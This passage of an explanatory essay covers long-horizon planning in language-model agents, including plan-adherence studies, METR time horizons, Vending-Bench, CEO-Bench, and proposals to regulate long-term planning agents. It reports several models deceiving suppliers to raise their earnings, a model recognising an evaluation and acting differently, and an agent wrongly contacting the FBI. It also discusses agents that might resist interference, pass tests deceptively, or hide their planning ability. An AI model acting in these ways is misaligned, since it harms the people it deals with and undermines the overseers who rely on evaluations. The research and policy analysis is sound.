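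Keeping to a plan for longer is therefore not always better planning, and it can make a planner look as if it is acting from habit. If someone removed the reward while a bold agent was on its way, the agent would keep going, just as the Q-learner walks down the corridor to an empty box. When it next made a plan, the agent would choose another target if it knew the reward was gone, whereas the Q-learner would have to make the trip at least once more to learn that. A devaluation test should therefore change the reward before the agent commits to a plan.

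### Do language-model agents follow their own plans?

Writing a plan does not guarantee that a language-model agent will follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents choose one of four planning modes before starting a task:

- *Predefined*: write the whole plan first and follow it without changes.
- *Sequential*: carry out one step at a time and revise the rest as needed.
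- *Hierarchical*: divide the task into sub-goals and assign them to separate workers.
- *Search*: write several plans, try each one, and let a judge pick the best result.

The agent wrote a plan in its chosen mode, then worked in an ordinary loop in which it reasoned, acted and read the result. The plan stayed in its context, but no software made the agent follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out all the checkable steps in order, with other actions allowed in between. The researchers tested three open models and ran each benchmark three times. The average share of attempts that kept to the plan was:

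| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents were less likely to follow longer plans, but some of this decline is unavoidable when a single missed step counts as a failure. An agent that followed each step 80 per cent of the time would complete a four-step plan 41 per cent of the time and a seven-step plan 21 per cent of the time. This effect is enough to explain DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld, which fell from 37 per cent for plans of four or five steps to 21 per cent for plans of six or seven. Gemma's fall from 50 to 5 per cent is too large to explain this way, and Gemma seems to have followed each step less reliably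 when the plan was longer.

The measure is also rough. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the checking program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34. The judges' agreement with each other was 0.35, so even people often disagree about whether an agent has followed a plan.

In a further condition, software carried out the plan in the mode the agent had chosen. If the agent chose the hierarchical mode, for example, the software sent each sub-goal to a worker in turn. The researchers also ran every mode on every task. DeepSeek's success rates on ALFWorld were:

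| How the agent worked | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44% |
| Plan in the text, ordinary loop | 48% |
| Software enforces the mode DeepSeek chose | 72% |
| Software always enforces the hierarchical mode | 84% |
| Software always enforces the search mode | 92% |

The search mode had an advantage because it made several attempts at each task. It still did better than three ordinary attempts with the same judge, so the extra attempts don't explain all of its success. The hierarchical result is easier to interpret, and suggests that having software organise the work helped far more than leaving a plan in the text. The gains were smaller elsewhere, with DeepSeek improving from 36 to 44 per cent on SWE-bench.

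The models showed little sign of matching the mode to the task. Each model's choices did not reliably work better than the same choices randomly reassigned among the tasks. Plans that another language model rated higher were not much more likely to succeed.

Commitment in Bratman's sense differs from following every step. An agent that skips "wash the cup" because the cup is already clean has kept to its goal. In the hierarchical mode, DeepSeek solved 84 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks but completed every part of its plan in only 37 per cent. A better test of commitment would measure whether agents change their plans when they have a good reason and keep them otherwise. Where software enforces the plan, any commitment belongs to the whole system, as the planning does in *Lookahead-R*.

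### How small errors add up

Agents can also fail while trying to follow a good plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured this by giving models the plan, so they never had to decide what to do next. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

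If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The same formula gives the number of steps a model can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success:

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when it is 0.999. Someone who tested only single steps would see an improvement of less than one percentage point, although the model could now complete tasks ten times as long. The improvement doesn't measure how far ahead the model plans, since the researchers made the plan.

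The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays the same, and that one uncorrected error ruins the task. A model that got 99 per cent of steps right and corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes would complete a 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time.

In the experiments, the error rate rose as the task went on. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but the share of its runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of the model's earlier answers. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong answers, even though its length was the same. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, and it also affected larger models. It may occur because models are trained to continue text, and a text that already contains mistakes is likely to contain more.

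Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up the numbers for 2,176 words with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six. These are models from 2025. A sum is also easier than most long tasks because a model can add the numbers in any order.

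### What a time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, mostly in software. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and then records how often a model succeeds. In a simple version of its method, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

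where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model would succeed at 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and only a third of 24-hour tasks.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

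A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how far ahead the model plans, and the model may finish much sooner. More importantly, a long task may need hardly any foresight. Sorting 2,000 invoices by date could take a person two days, but an agent could do it by dealing with whichever invoice came next, since each needs only one decision and the order in which they are handled hardly matters. Choosing a pension, by contrast, might take someone ten minutes but require thinking thirty years ahead.

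In many software tasks, unlike in sorting invoices, a bad design decision in the first hour can cause trouble in the tenth. But an agent can sometimes make up for poor foresight by running tests and fixing what fails. A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can keep making progress without supervision. To measure foresight, METR would need pairs of tasks that take people the same amount of time but differ in how much the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

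### A year with a vending machine

Early decisions matter more in simulated businesses because they affect the rest of the run. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 and a vending machine to run. The models had to email suppliers, keep the machine stocked, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each job is simple, but a run used around 25 million tokens, and the model saw only the last 30,000. It could save notes about anything earlier.

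Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in money and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, it sold nothing. In its shortest run, Sonnet thought an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and wrongly concluded that the business had failed. It announced that it was closing the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

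Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up. More storage might not have helped, since Sonnet never reread the long daily summaries it wrote in its notes.

Newer models do much better on a harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and scores only the money in the bank at the end. Suppliers may cheat, deliveries may fail, and customers may demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

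These scores show that current models can keep a simple business running for a year. They are weaker evidence about planning, because a model can also earn more by bargaining harder or by deceiving suppliers, as all three models in the September post did. A model's suspicions can also affect its score. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after recognising the test and recalling details of the paper about it. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

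*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) sets a harder problem, in which an agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Advertising and research cost money now and pay off weeks later, if at all, while competitors and customers' tastes keep changing. At the start of each simulated week, the software clears the record of what the agent has done. The agent keeps only its instructions and a file of its own notes, so a specific plan can carry over from one week to the next only through those notes or the state of the company.

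Each of the 16 models had three attempts. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million, but Fable 5 went bankrupt once and Sol twice. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only other model to finish any run with more money than it started with.

A simple program with no language model made $15.8 million and beat every model over 500 days. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers, and adjusted capacity to recent use, without looking ahead while it ran. However, the researchers had chosen its settings by trying many combinations in the simulation, so they had already found out which ones paid off later. The models had no such chance to practise.

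The study also tested foresight more directly by having the agents predict each week how much cash they would have four weeks later. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weakest models. This fits the idea that better forecasts lead to better decisions, but the comparison covers only five models, and the two leaders may be better at everything. In a 50-day version, none of the tested models made a profit. Chen and colleagues take this to show that models struggle to coordinate decisions even towards a near goal, though 50 days may also be too short for some investments to pay off.

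### Regulating long-term planning agents

How to measure long-term planning could become a legal question. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed rules for *long-term planning agents*. They define these roughly as algorithms designed to produce plans and to favor those they expect to do more for a given goal over a long time. They worry that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have a reason to stop people from interfering with its goal or its reward.

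They also doubt that tests could show whether a capable agent is safe. The agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to do harm would itself be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. They did not think the systems of 2024 were capable enough to be dangerous in this way.

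One difficulty is the word "designed", since nobody designed the Sokoban network to produce plans, but it learned to make them. Dung avoids this by asking what a system can do. A regulator has a reason to prefer the narrower wording, because developers can document how they trained a system more easily than anyone can list its abilities. But training records can mislead too, because a network like the supervised mimic of DQN could learn to act like a long-term planner by copying one.

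"Expect" is also ambiguous. If a cached value counts as an expectation, the definition covers the Q-learner in the corridor. If only explicit predictions count, a company could avoid the rules by training a system without a model of the environment, even if the system had learned to pursue the same distant rewards.

"Long" is the hardest word to define. A law could limit the length of training episodes, but an agent trained on hour-long tasks might still pursue a goal for months by using notes. The agents in *CEO-Bench* have to work this way from week to week. A limit on METR's time horizon would be no better, because it would treat a system that sorts invoices for two days as a long-term planner. Any limit strict enough to catch every dangerous system would probably also cover many useful ones, such as an agent that maintains a company's software.

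A workable test would have to start with how the system was trained. Regulators would need to know the longest delay between an action and a result that affected how training reinforced that action. They should count results that reached the system indirectly, through an overseer who had seen what happened or through data from another system.

Regulators would also need to test how an agent responds to a change that matters only later. For example, they could tell one copy of an agent running a shop that its main supplier will close in 20 days, and tell another copy that it will close in 200. If only the first copy starts looking for a new supplier today, the agent's planning reaches 20 days but perhaps not 200. The second copy might also have worked out that it could safely wait, so the regulators should include cases where only early action would help. They could then interrupt the agent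 or delete some of its notes to see whether it returns to its goal. These tests would have to use the tools and software that customers would give the agent, since these can extend how far ahead it plans.

An agent that suspected it was being tested might not behave as it would elsewhere. Claude Fable 5.2 earned less when it mistook ordinary business problems for traps, and a more capable system could deliberately hide its ability to plan ahead. Long-range planning in a test would be good evidence of that ability, but its absence would not be enough to rule it out in a system whose training rewarded distant results.
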